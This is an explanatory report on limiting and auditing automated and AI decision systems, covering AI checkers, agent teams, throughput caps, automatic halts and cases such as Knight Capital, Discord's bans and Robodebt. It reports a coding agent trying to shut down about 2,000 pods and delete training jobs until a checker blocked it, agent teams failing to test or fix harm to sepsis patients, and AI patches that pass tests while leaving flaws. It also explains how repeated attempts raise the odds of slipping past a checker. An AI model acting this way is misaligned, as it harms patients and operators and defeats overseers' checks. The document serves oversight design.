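A model that can spot a payment above the limit may be useless for checking work that experts struggle to assess. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and chance could explain the scores of almost all the models. Each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

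The researchers who set the human standard agreed on only 53% of comparisons at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the study kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. It reached 77% after the study also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people spent too little time on each proposal, about ten minutes, and that the model did little reasoning and no web searches. More time might improve both results.

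*InsightPro* (2026) is more encouraging about the same kind of work. Three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores did with one another (0.57). The model matched the experts less well on soundness, which was also where the experts agreed least with one another. A checker may therefore be good at telling which ideas are new or important but poor at telling which would work. An organisation can't assume that a checker that does well on one part of a job will do well on the rest.

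### When agents check one another

Many organisations now have several agents divide up a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not automatically provide a check on the agents' work. The study extended earlier work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

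One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

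The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the recommender. The pattern resembles what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so these results also depend on a checker being accurate.

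Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did making every agent responsible for safety. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points when one programmer was named safety lead, with authority to change any file. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team, compared with 24 with a single agent. The drawback was that catching more cases meant treating more patients, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with other companies' models. Still, an organisation can easily apply the idea by giving one agent the job of testing the end result and the power to block it, and by naming an employee who is responsible for that agent.

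### Checking the checker

A checker needs checking too, and if another model does it, somebody has to check that model. Critics can fairly say that this only moves the problem. The usual reply is that auditing one checker takes far less time than auditing every decision. Testing it on 1,100 cases at 3 minutes each takes 55 hours, whereas reading all 50,000 decisions takes 2,500 hours a day. The checking also stops after one step, because people supply the right answers for the test.

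The reply holds only while the test results still apply to the checker in use, so the 55 hours must be spent again after every update to either model. The 100 known errors are also hard to collect, because at an error rate of 1.3% reviewers would have to read about 7,800 random decisions to find them. Most organisations will instead use errors found in past appeals and audits, and the checker will probably do better on those than on kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

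A random sample of the decisions that the checker passed can reveal some of the errors it missed. Reading 400 a day takes 20 hours, and they will contain about one error on average. That is too few to measure the detection rate quickly, but each error is worth investigating because the checker may be missing every similar case.

A software checker that people test occasionally is much better for catching errors than for measuring how common they are. It can direct reviewers to hundreds of errors a day, but measuring the error rate precisely still takes thousands of human judgments. This approach is weakest for work like the research proposals in *TASTE*, where experts often disagree about the right answer, so people auditing the checker have no firm standard to judge it against.

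## Limiting how many decisions are made between checks

A fast system keeps making decisions while people or other programs check its earlier ones. A *throughput limit* caps how many decisions, or how much value, the system may process in a period or before the next check. This limits how much damage a fault can do before someone finds it, though it doesn't make decisions more accurate or help anyone find errors sooner.

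### How many errors a fault can cause

Let *v* be the number of decisions an hour, *p* the error rate while a fault lasts, and *t* the hours between the start of the fault and the moment someone stops it. The number of wrong decisions is then

*v* × *p* × *t*.

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions an hour, a fault makes 5% of them wrong, and staff find the fault after six hours. By then the system will have made 120,000 decisions, 6,000 of them wrong. If each error costs $200, the errors cost $1.2 million in total.

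Testing before release can lower *p*, and alerts and audits can shorten *t*, but nobody knows in advance how bad the next fault will be or when someone will notice it. The organisation can choose *v* directly. It can also make the system pause after a fixed number of decisions until someone checks them, which caps *v* × *t*.

The formula counts each error once, so it underestimates the harm when later decisions build on earlier ones. Reid and colleagues note that when AI agents carry out long plans, early errors compound at every later step.

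### From tolerable harm to a cap

To set a cap, the organisation decides how much harm it could tolerate from one undetected fault. The number of decisions it can allow between checks is

tolerable harm / (harm per error × *p*).

An organization that can tolerate $100,000 in losses, at $200 per error, can accept 500 errors. If a fault makes 5% of decisions wrong, it can allow at most 10,000 decisions between checks. The hard part is choosing this error rate, *p*, because it describes a fault that hasn't happened yet.

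| Share of decisions the fault makes wrong | Decisions allowed between checks | Time at 20,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 10,000 | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 2,500 | 7.5 minutes |
| 100% | 500 | 1.5 minutes |

The organisation can base its choice on faults that it or others have had. About 85% of Michigan's fully automated fraud findings turned out to be wrong, and a cap based on that figure would be about 590 decisions between checks. The calculation also assumes every check catches the fault. If checks miss it half the time, the average number of errors doubles.

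### Caps on number and value

A cap per hour is the easiest limit to build, because the software only has to count, and it works even against faults nobody anticipated, but it doesn't force anyone to check the decisions. If staff check every six hours, a cap of 1,667 decisions an hour limits the total between checks to about 10,000. If nobody checks for the 62 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the same cap allows about 103,000 decisions, and a 5% fault makes more than 5,000 of them wrong. A cap on the number of decisions between checks is safer because the system stops if a check doesn't happen.

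A cap on the total value of decisions made between checks suits payments, where a few decisions may involve most of the money. It also limits small payments that add up to a large sum. It doesn't help people whose claims an insurer wrongly refuses, unless the insurer also caps the total value of claims its system may refuse in a day.

A cap should count effects rather than commands. In one session at Anthropic, a coding agent tried to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The company's automated checker blocked it. A limit on commands per hour might not have stopped it, because one command can affect thousands of machines.

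### Lots and staged release

An organisation can group decisions into lots and release each lot only after a random sample passes review. Suppose reviewers read 200 decisions from every lot of 10,000 and hold the lot if they find more than four errors. At a normal error rate of 0.5%, they would hold fewer than one lot in 200. If a fault raised the rate to 5% and reviewers recognised 80% of the errors they saw, they would still release about 10% of the affected lots.

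The decisions in a held lot haven't taken effect, so most faults of this size would harm nobody. On average, about 50 wrong decisions would take effect before reviewers held a lot, compared with about 550 if reviewers checked decisions only after they took effect. Twenty reviewers spending 3 minutes on each case can check a sample of 200 in half an hour, which is also how long the system takes to fill the next lot. Smaller lots would reduce the harm from a missed fault, but each would need a sample of nearly the same size, so halving the lot size would double the number of cases to read.

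In *staged release*, a new version of a system first handles a small share of cases, and the organisation raises that share if the results are good. The table uses the fault from the first example and again assumes that it is found after six hours.

| Share of cases the new version handles | Wrong decisions before anyone stops it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60 |
| 5% | 300 |
| 25% | 1,500 |
| 100% | 6,000 |

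The old version handles the remaining cases, so staff can compare the two versions on the same day's work. Each stage has to last long enough for faults to appear. At 1%, the new version makes 200 decisions an hour, so a fault that affects one case in 1,000 will appear about once every five hours. Staging protects only against faults that come with the new version. A broken data feed can affect every version at once.

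### Automatic halts

A system can also stop itself when some measure leaves its normal range. Suppose it normally refuses 35% of claims, and a fault makes it refuse another 5% of claims that it should have paid. The software counts refusals in every batch of 1,000 decisions and halts if there are more than 395, which is about three standard deviations above normal. This check would catch the fault after roughly five minutes on average, with about 80 errors instead of 6,000. It would also halt the system by mistake about once in 40 hours of operation, or more often if decisions are correlated.

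This limit reacts faster than the others described here, but it can only catch faults that change the measure it relies on. If a fault wrongly refuses some claims and wrongly pays the same number of others, the refusal rate stays the same.

Another kind of halt is triggered by the checker's blocks. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Each new attempt is another chance for the checker to miss a dangerous command. If it misses 11% of them and an agent keeps proposing new ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 30% after three attempts and 90% after 20, assuming the misses are independent. The real risk is lower because most blocked agents look for a safer way instead.

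The person who takes over is the weak point, as the experiment with paid testers showed. People may pay more attention when requests are uncommon. Anthropic reports that only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company and early user of the checker, include any block.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty program traded for 45 minutes. The program didn't use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains why the company's limit didn't stop anything.

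The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 engineers updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. They meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed it on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so installing the code in stages apparently never tested it on the orders it was meant for.

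Around 8:01 that morning, Knight's system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had any mechanism to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg too. By the end, Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

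Knight's unwanted positions piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight was adding about $2.5 million in positions every second, so a limit that blocked new orders would have stopped the program within about a second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions. At that rate, $2 million in positions would have lost about $140,000.

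Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS. According to the SEC, the company could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls in 2011, but they mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

### The Market Access Rule

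Knight had broken the *Market Access Rule*, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule requires controls that can block an order before it reaches the market. They must be reasonably designed to stop

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders outside set limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period;
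- orders that look like duplicates.

Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the company had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still counted it as a violation.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the faulty program had already cost Knight, so the loss was a much stronger reason to have working limits. That incentive is missing when the harm falls on someone else, such as a patient whose claim an insurer refuses.

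The rule lets each broker decide the size of the limits but specifies where they must be applied. An organisation can run the same tests on a claims system just before each decision takes effect. The software would check the running total, any unusual number of decisions in a short period and repeated decisions on the same claim.

### When the work grows faster than the staff

A cap set for today's volume will seem too tight as volume grows, and managers may prefer to hire reviewers instead. Naito shows mathematically why hiring alone eventually fails.

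The reviewer time needed in a period is *V* × *L*, as in the capacity condition. If the volume grows by 20% a year and the time per case by 8%, the load grows by about 30%, because 1.20 × 1.08 ≈ 1.30. This growth is compound, so each year's increase is larger than the last. Naito assumes that hiring and training add about the same amount of capacity every year. With *g* as the yearly growth of the load, *s* as the capacity at the start divided by the load, and *a* as the capacity added each year as a share of the original, the load reaches capacity after *t* years, when

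(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*).

The left side eventually overtakes the right for any *s* and *a*. Without yearly hiring, *t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*). At 30% growth, doubling the capacity adds ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years, to *t*. A second doubling adds another 2.6 years but requires twice as many new reviewers as the first. The table applies the formula to an organisation that uses half its capacity at the start.

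| Measure | Years until the load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None, with 30% growth | 2.6 |
| Add 10% of the original capacity every year | 3.9 |
| Double the capacity at once | 5.3 |
| Cut growth from 30% to 15% | 5.0 |
| Stop growth | Never |

Halving the growth rate helps nearly as much as doubling the staff and doesn't require paying anyone. Hiring could keep up only if the staff also grew by 30% every year. Naito accepts that better supervision may be enough where an organisation controls its own caseload, as an insurer partly does.

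To limit the work that reaches reviewers, Naito's proposed design, Flow-by-Flow, uses software to score each submission by things it can count, such as pages, references and, for patents, claims. The software doesn't judge quality, because an AI model would make mistakes of its own and human judges would use up the time the design is meant to save. It divides each count by the usual count in that field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results. A submission with twice the usual number of all three would score 8, and one with ten times the usual number of pages but fewer claims and references than usual would score 10.

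The institution also caps the total time that reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Ordinary submissions join the queue directly. People whose submissions score above a threshold, or who have used up their allowance, must first give up some of their own time. In Naito's example, they wait at an office that checks their identity, and the wait is two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. Naito doesn't recommend this method, which would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away. Naito uses it only to show that an institution can place a burden on each submission without using reviewers' time or favouring the rich as heavily as a fee would.

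The cap keeps reviews thorough because reviewers never have to rush to finish the week's submissions, but it doesn't limit the queue. If 130 hours of work arrive each week and reviewers do 100, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week. After a year it is 1,560 hours, and a new submission waits almost 16 weeks. The institution then has to turn work away, hold a lottery or accept longer delays. Naito sees an advantage in having a queue that people can see and argue about, because careless review would be hidden from them.

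In Naito's 100,000 simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with extra supervision alone. But Naito assumed the parameters instead of measuring them. There is no direct evidence that review time per case is growing, and nobody has tried the scoring system. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, the advantage would disappear in most simulations. The growth formula doesn't depend on these assumptions, but any overload date calculated from it for a real institution does.

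### Limits on papers and patent claims

arXiv, the largest online repository for research papers that have not yet been through peer review, has used this kind of limit since 1 October 2026. Each person may submit two papers a calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap and gives the numbers behind it. The repository received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth therefore rose from about 10% a year to about 40%. By Naito's formula, doubling the number of moderators would buy only two years at that rate.

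arXiv's moderators are volunteers. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers, which can delay good ones by days or weeks. The limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon. It doesn't count papers that a co-author submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting.

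In October, the first month under the limit, submissions rose 4% from September's total to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge by, and the number might have been higher without the limit. But a limit per person doesn't limit the total, since about 21,000 people can submit 42,000 papers at two each, and every new author can add two more. A better test would be whether moderators now have more time for each paper and whether good papers appear sooner.

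SocArXiv, a smaller repository for social science, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Such a ban reduces the load, but it also keeps out good papers on the subject.

The US patent office tried to limit the size of applications long before AI could write them. A patent's *claims* are the numbered statements that define what it protects, and each one gives the examiner more to check. Naito reports that in 2007 the office adopted a rule that entitled applicants to 25 claims, of which five could be independent, meaning that they don't refer back to another claim. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009. Institutions that want to limit what outsiders may submit therefore need clear legal authority. An organisation usually has more freedom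 to slow down its own system, though it may have legal deadlines for its decisions.

### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

When AI speeds up one step of a job and the next step still depends on people, unreviewed work can pile up, as it has in software security. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws in important software that attackers could exploit. By October, its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but staff had been able to review only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

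The security company VulnCheck has followed the project through Anthropic's public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, its researcher Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in early September, of which 202 were marked as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

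The gap between finding and fixing flaws is real, but dividing 217 by 37,966 would exaggerate it, because nobody can fix a flaw before hearing about it. Anthropic had reported 4,866 other flaws to the people who maintain the software, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

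In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service that sends reports only to projects that choose to join. VulnCheck objects that maintainers must still work out which reports are correct. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

AI could also write the fixes, but somebody has to check those too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under various conditions. Few of the repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing how the software worked. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are a small sample.

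It makes more sense to send maintainers only as many flaws as they can handle, starting with the most dangerous, than to slow down the search, because attackers can look for the same flaws.

### What caps cost and how people get around them

Holding lots also delays correct decisions, so an organisation should compare the harm from the delay with the harm the cap prevents.

Suppose the system that makes 20,000 decisions an hour runs six hours a day and has a 5% fault once in 200 working days. Checking every lot would prevent nearly $1.2 million of harm each time the fault occurred, or just under $6,000 a day on average. The checks would take the twenty reviewers 120 hours a day in total, which costs $6,000 at $50 an hour. They would therefore save only about as much as they cost, even if the half-hour wait harmed nobody.

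An automatic halt would prevent most of the same harm for much less money, if the fault affects something the halt measures. Holding lots is worthwhile where each error does more than $200 of harm, where faults are frequent, or where the organisation needs the samples anyway to estimate its error rate. It may also be worthwhile for an organisation that couldn't survive one very bad day, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses. Naito suggests exempting urgent cases by their formal type, so that nobody has to judge each request to skip the queue.

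People also find ways around caps. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that Naito cites. Where an office charges for claims but not for length, applications have grown longer. A limit on the number of actions an agent may take encourages its developers to put more into each action. Counting the total value and effects of the actions makes this harder. A manager with a growing queue may also raise the cap for one busy week and never lower it again, so someone outside the team should have to approve any increase. Reviewers may start passing doubtful lots, which seeded cases can reveal.

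### Raising a cap as evidence accumulates

A more accurate system can safely make more decisions between checks. An organisation that tolerates 500 errors between checks can set the limit on decisions by dividing 500 by the highest plausible error rate given its audits. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of *n* decisions, that rate is about 3/*n* by the rule of three, or 3/(0.8*n*) if they recognise only 80% of errors.

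| Randomly chosen cases reviewed without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | Decisions allowed between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 375 | 1% | 50,000 |
| 750 | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 3,750 | 0.1% | 500,000 |

If reviewers find errors, the auditor uses the upper end of the exact confidence interval instead. Twelve errors in 2,400 cases gave an upper limit of 0.87%, or 1.09% after allowing for missed errors, so the cap would be about 46,000 decisions.

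This evidence covers only errors the system makes in normal operation, and a new fault can be far worse. Knight's router had handled at least 1% of US stock trading before it failed. The organisation therefore needs a second cap, based on a bad fault and how long it would take to find, and should apply the lower of the two.

The second cap can rise when the organisation shows that it detects faults faster. To test this, it can plant a fault in a test copy of the system, without telling the staff who monitor it, and time how long they take to stop it. With a 5% fault and a tolerance of 500 errors, a detection time of six hours allows 1,667 decisions an hour. One hour allows 10,000, and half an hour allows the full 20,000. The organisation should use the slowest of several tests, including some at night and at weekends, because a real fault can start at any time.

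Both caps, like probation, should start again after any significant change, so a system that changes every few weeks may rarely run at full speed.

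## Stopping a fault and correcting its decisions

A cap limits how many wrong decisions a fault can cause, but somebody still has to stop the system, find those decisions and correct them. This work grows each day the fault lasts. Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions a day and an update makes 2% of them wrong. Deciding a case again takes 15 minutes, five times as long as an ordinary review, because the reviewer has to get the correct facts, change the records and write to the person affected.

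| | Caught after one day | Caught after nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Time to decide them again | 250 hours | 2,250 hours |
| Working days for twenty reviewers | 2 | 19 |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $12,500 | $112,500 |

The eight extra days cost $100,000 in staff time. If each error does $200 of harm, the extra days also add $1.6 million of harm. The twenty reviewers do no ordinary reviews during the 19 days they spend on corrections, so they miss other errors.

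A daily audit of 400 randomly chosen decisions would probably have caught this fault on the first day. If the normal error rate is 0.5% and reviewers recognise 80% of errors, they will usually find one or two errors in the sample. With the fault, they would find about eight. A control chart for this sample signals at six errors, so it would have about an 80% chance of signalling that day. Reviewing the sample would take 20 hours.

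### Who may stop the system

Any staff member who monitors the system should be able to stop it at any hour without anyone else's approval. Automatic halts help, but they react only to measures chosen in advance. Good reasons to stop include a signal on the control chart, several successful appeals with the same cause, and a single decision that should be impossible under the rules.

Staff shouldn't wait for proof of a fault before stopping the system. In the example, the fault does $200,000 of harm a day. If holding all the decisions for a day costs $20,000 in delays, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%. Someone who stops the system at a 10% chance will be wrong nine times out of ten, so the organisation must not punish staff for false alarms.

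The calculation changes if delay does more harm than the fault. Holding 50,000 benefit payments might leave people without rent money, at a cost far above $200,000. In that case, staff need a way to stop harmful decisions, such as refusals and debt notices, while payments continue.

Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. The manager responsible for the system and someone outside the team should both have to approve the restart, after seeing what caused the fault and a random sample of the corrected version's decisions that contains no errors.

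### What replaces it in the meantime

The quickest replacement is the previous version of the system, if the fault came with an update and the old version still works with current data. Staff should stop the system before switching to it. Knight Capital's engineers removed new code while the market was open, which spread the faulty program from one server to eight.

When a large system is stopped, people can make only a small share of its decisions. The twenty reviewers could decide at most 2,400 of each day's 50,000 cases. The organisation should set out in advance which cases can't wait, such as urgent medical treatment, and what happens to the others while they wait. For example, existing benefits can continue and debt collection can stop.

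Operators can switch some systems off for a while without replacing them. *Tumblr automated account bans march 2026* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that after an automated moderation system wrongly flagged Tumblr users, the site's owner, Automattic, restored their accounts and disabled the system while it worked on improvements.

### Finding every affected decision

Reading all 450,000 decisions from the nine days would take 22,500 hours, ten times as long as correcting the 9,000 wrong ones. Good decision records make most of this reading unnecessary.

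1. Find out when the fault began, from the log of changes to the model, its instructions, its rules and its data. The first complaint usually comes later.
2. List every decision since then that used the faulty version, rule or data source.
3. Run the saved inputs through the corrected system and pick out the decisions that change. A language model will also change a few answers by chance, so a person has to check these cases.
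4. Review a random sample of the decisions that did not change, in case the search missed some.
5. Trace what happened next. A false fraud finding may have led another system to refuse a loan or seize a tax refund.

The fourth step needs a fairly large sample. If the search picks out 9,000 decisions, 441,000 remain. If a sample of 300 of them contains no affected cases, then by the rule of three there could still be as many as about 4,400 in the remainder. Checking 3,000 and finding none would reduce that limit to about 440 and take 150 hours.

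Correcting decisions only for people who complain is much cheaper but leaves most of the errors in place. If 11.5% of those affected appealed, the same share as for treatment refusals in Medicare Advantage, and every appeal succeeded, the organisation would correct 1,035 decisions and leave 7,965 standing. It would also have fewer reminders of the fault, because fewer people would still be complaining.

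### Deciding the cases again and paying people back

The first step is to suspend the effects of every decision on the list by restoring accounts and stopping collections. Reviewers then decide each case on the full facts, under the rule that applied at the time, without seeing the system's original answer.

When the sums are small, reversing every decision can be cheaper than checking each one. Suppose a search produces a list of 12,000 charges, of which 9,000 are wrong. Checking them all at $12.50 each costs $150,000. If each charge is $30, refunding all of them costs the organisation $90,000 in refunds on the 3,000 correct charges. Checking becomes cheaper when each charge is more than $50.

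The organisation should write to the people affected by the error, even if they never noticed it. The letter should state what went wrong, what the organisation has changed, how much it will pay and when. The organisation should pay refunds and interest without an application, since it already knows the amounts. Other losses, such as a missed rent payment or a lost job, require evidence from the person, so the letter should also explain how to claim for them. Some people will have gained from the fault, and the organisation should consider letting them keep small sums.

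### Discord's 8,400 bans

The chat platform Discord reversed a large batch of automated decisions in July 2026. Its software, which compares users' images with known illegal material, had mistaken harmless grids for matches. One user said they were permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a screenshot of the game Minecraft (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

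Discord had expected false matches. According to its statement, which donn reproduces in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, the software was supposed to pause a user's uploads until an employee had looked at the image. A bug banned the account instead. The same bug kept the ban in place after employees cleared the image, so the reviewers' correct decisions had no effect.

Discord first announced that it had restored about 200 accounts banned over one weekend. It then disclosed about 8,200 earlier bans, going back to May, and said it had reversed those too. Correcting only the weekend's bans would have left about 98% of the total in place. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* notes that a reader-written correction attached to Discord's post disputes that everyone got their account back.

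The 200 bans that prompted the announcement came at a rate of about 100 a day over that weekend, which was not unusually high. Earlier bans had averaged between 130 and 240 a day, depending on when in May they began, but now users were complaining publicly. Checking each day whether accounts that employees had cleared were still banned would have exposed the bug in May. The image matching and the bug were separate faults, so better matching alone would have left some innocent users with bans that no reviewer could lift.

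### How Robodebt produced false debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on it in 2023. The scheme used a simple automated rule and no machine learning.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains the rule. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software divided that total equally among the fortnights. If a fortnight's share was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the person as overpaid unless they proved otherwise. The debt was the amount of benefit the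 person would have lost that fortnight by earning that much.

The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a former student who worked full-time for six months and then claimed benefits while studying. If the job paid A$26,000, averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 after the job ended. Uneven pay was common in Australia, where about 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Michigan's MiDAS system made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

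Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had used mismatches with tax data only to choose files for review. Each year its staff examined about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, getting detailed pay records from the employer. From September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. This often-quoted comparison is correct, but it compares completed reviews with first notices, and not every notice led to a debt.

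The government saved staff time by making recipients investigate. They had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging. The department often added a 10% penalty, without evidence that the person had failed to report anything.

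### Why the warnings didn't stop it

Officials received warnings before the scheme began and throughout its life.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was legal | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which stated that no new law was needed |
| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact | Launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots |
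| December 2016 and January 2017 | Newspapers reported false debts, and the main welfare organisation wrote to the minister | Defended the scheme publicly and paused it briefly |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Never had the advice finalised and didn't act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't prove a debt in a court case | Recalculated that person's debt as zero and continued the scheme |
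| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | Stopped raising debts from averaging alone, in November |

The pause in January 2017 was the best chance to end the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Human Services used the pause to deal with problems in recipients' experience of the system, but kept the averaging. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme at the time and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department sent a new opinion in favour of averaging, but not the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman asked again, the department sent the 2014 advice and falsely said that the scheme had since changed.

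The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 concluded that the system followed the law, and the scheme resumed. Ministers then cited the report against their critics. People who want a system restarted may control what an investigator sees, so a restart needs evidence from someone who can open the files directly.

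Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them.

The department did the same in the 2019 court case, recalculating the woman's debt from her actual income instead of letting the court rule on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). When a former manager told the inquiry that the department still considered averaging valid, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked why it hadn't defended the method in court. By correcting each successful complainant's debt, the department kept the rule from being tested until a second case led the Federal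 Court to declare that averaged income couldn't establish a debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that senior officials be told of important tribunal rulings, that agencies generally stop collecting disputed debts, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. These measures would make a similar fault harder to hide. But none of them would let an outside body stop a system, so a determined agency could keep running it for some time.

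Robodebt is relevant to AI systems even though its rule was simple enough to check with a calculator. Officials could make many decisions cheaply and expected to save money, while recipients had to prove the software wrong. A language model can create the same conditions, and its mistakes may be harder to demonstrate because it has no single formula for a lawyer to examine. A better model might have flagged that annual pay is a poor guide to fortnightly income, but it would still have needed the fortnightly figures.

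### The cost of putting it right

In May 2020 the government announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had been overpaid, but identifying them would have required the investigations that the scheme was designed to avoid.

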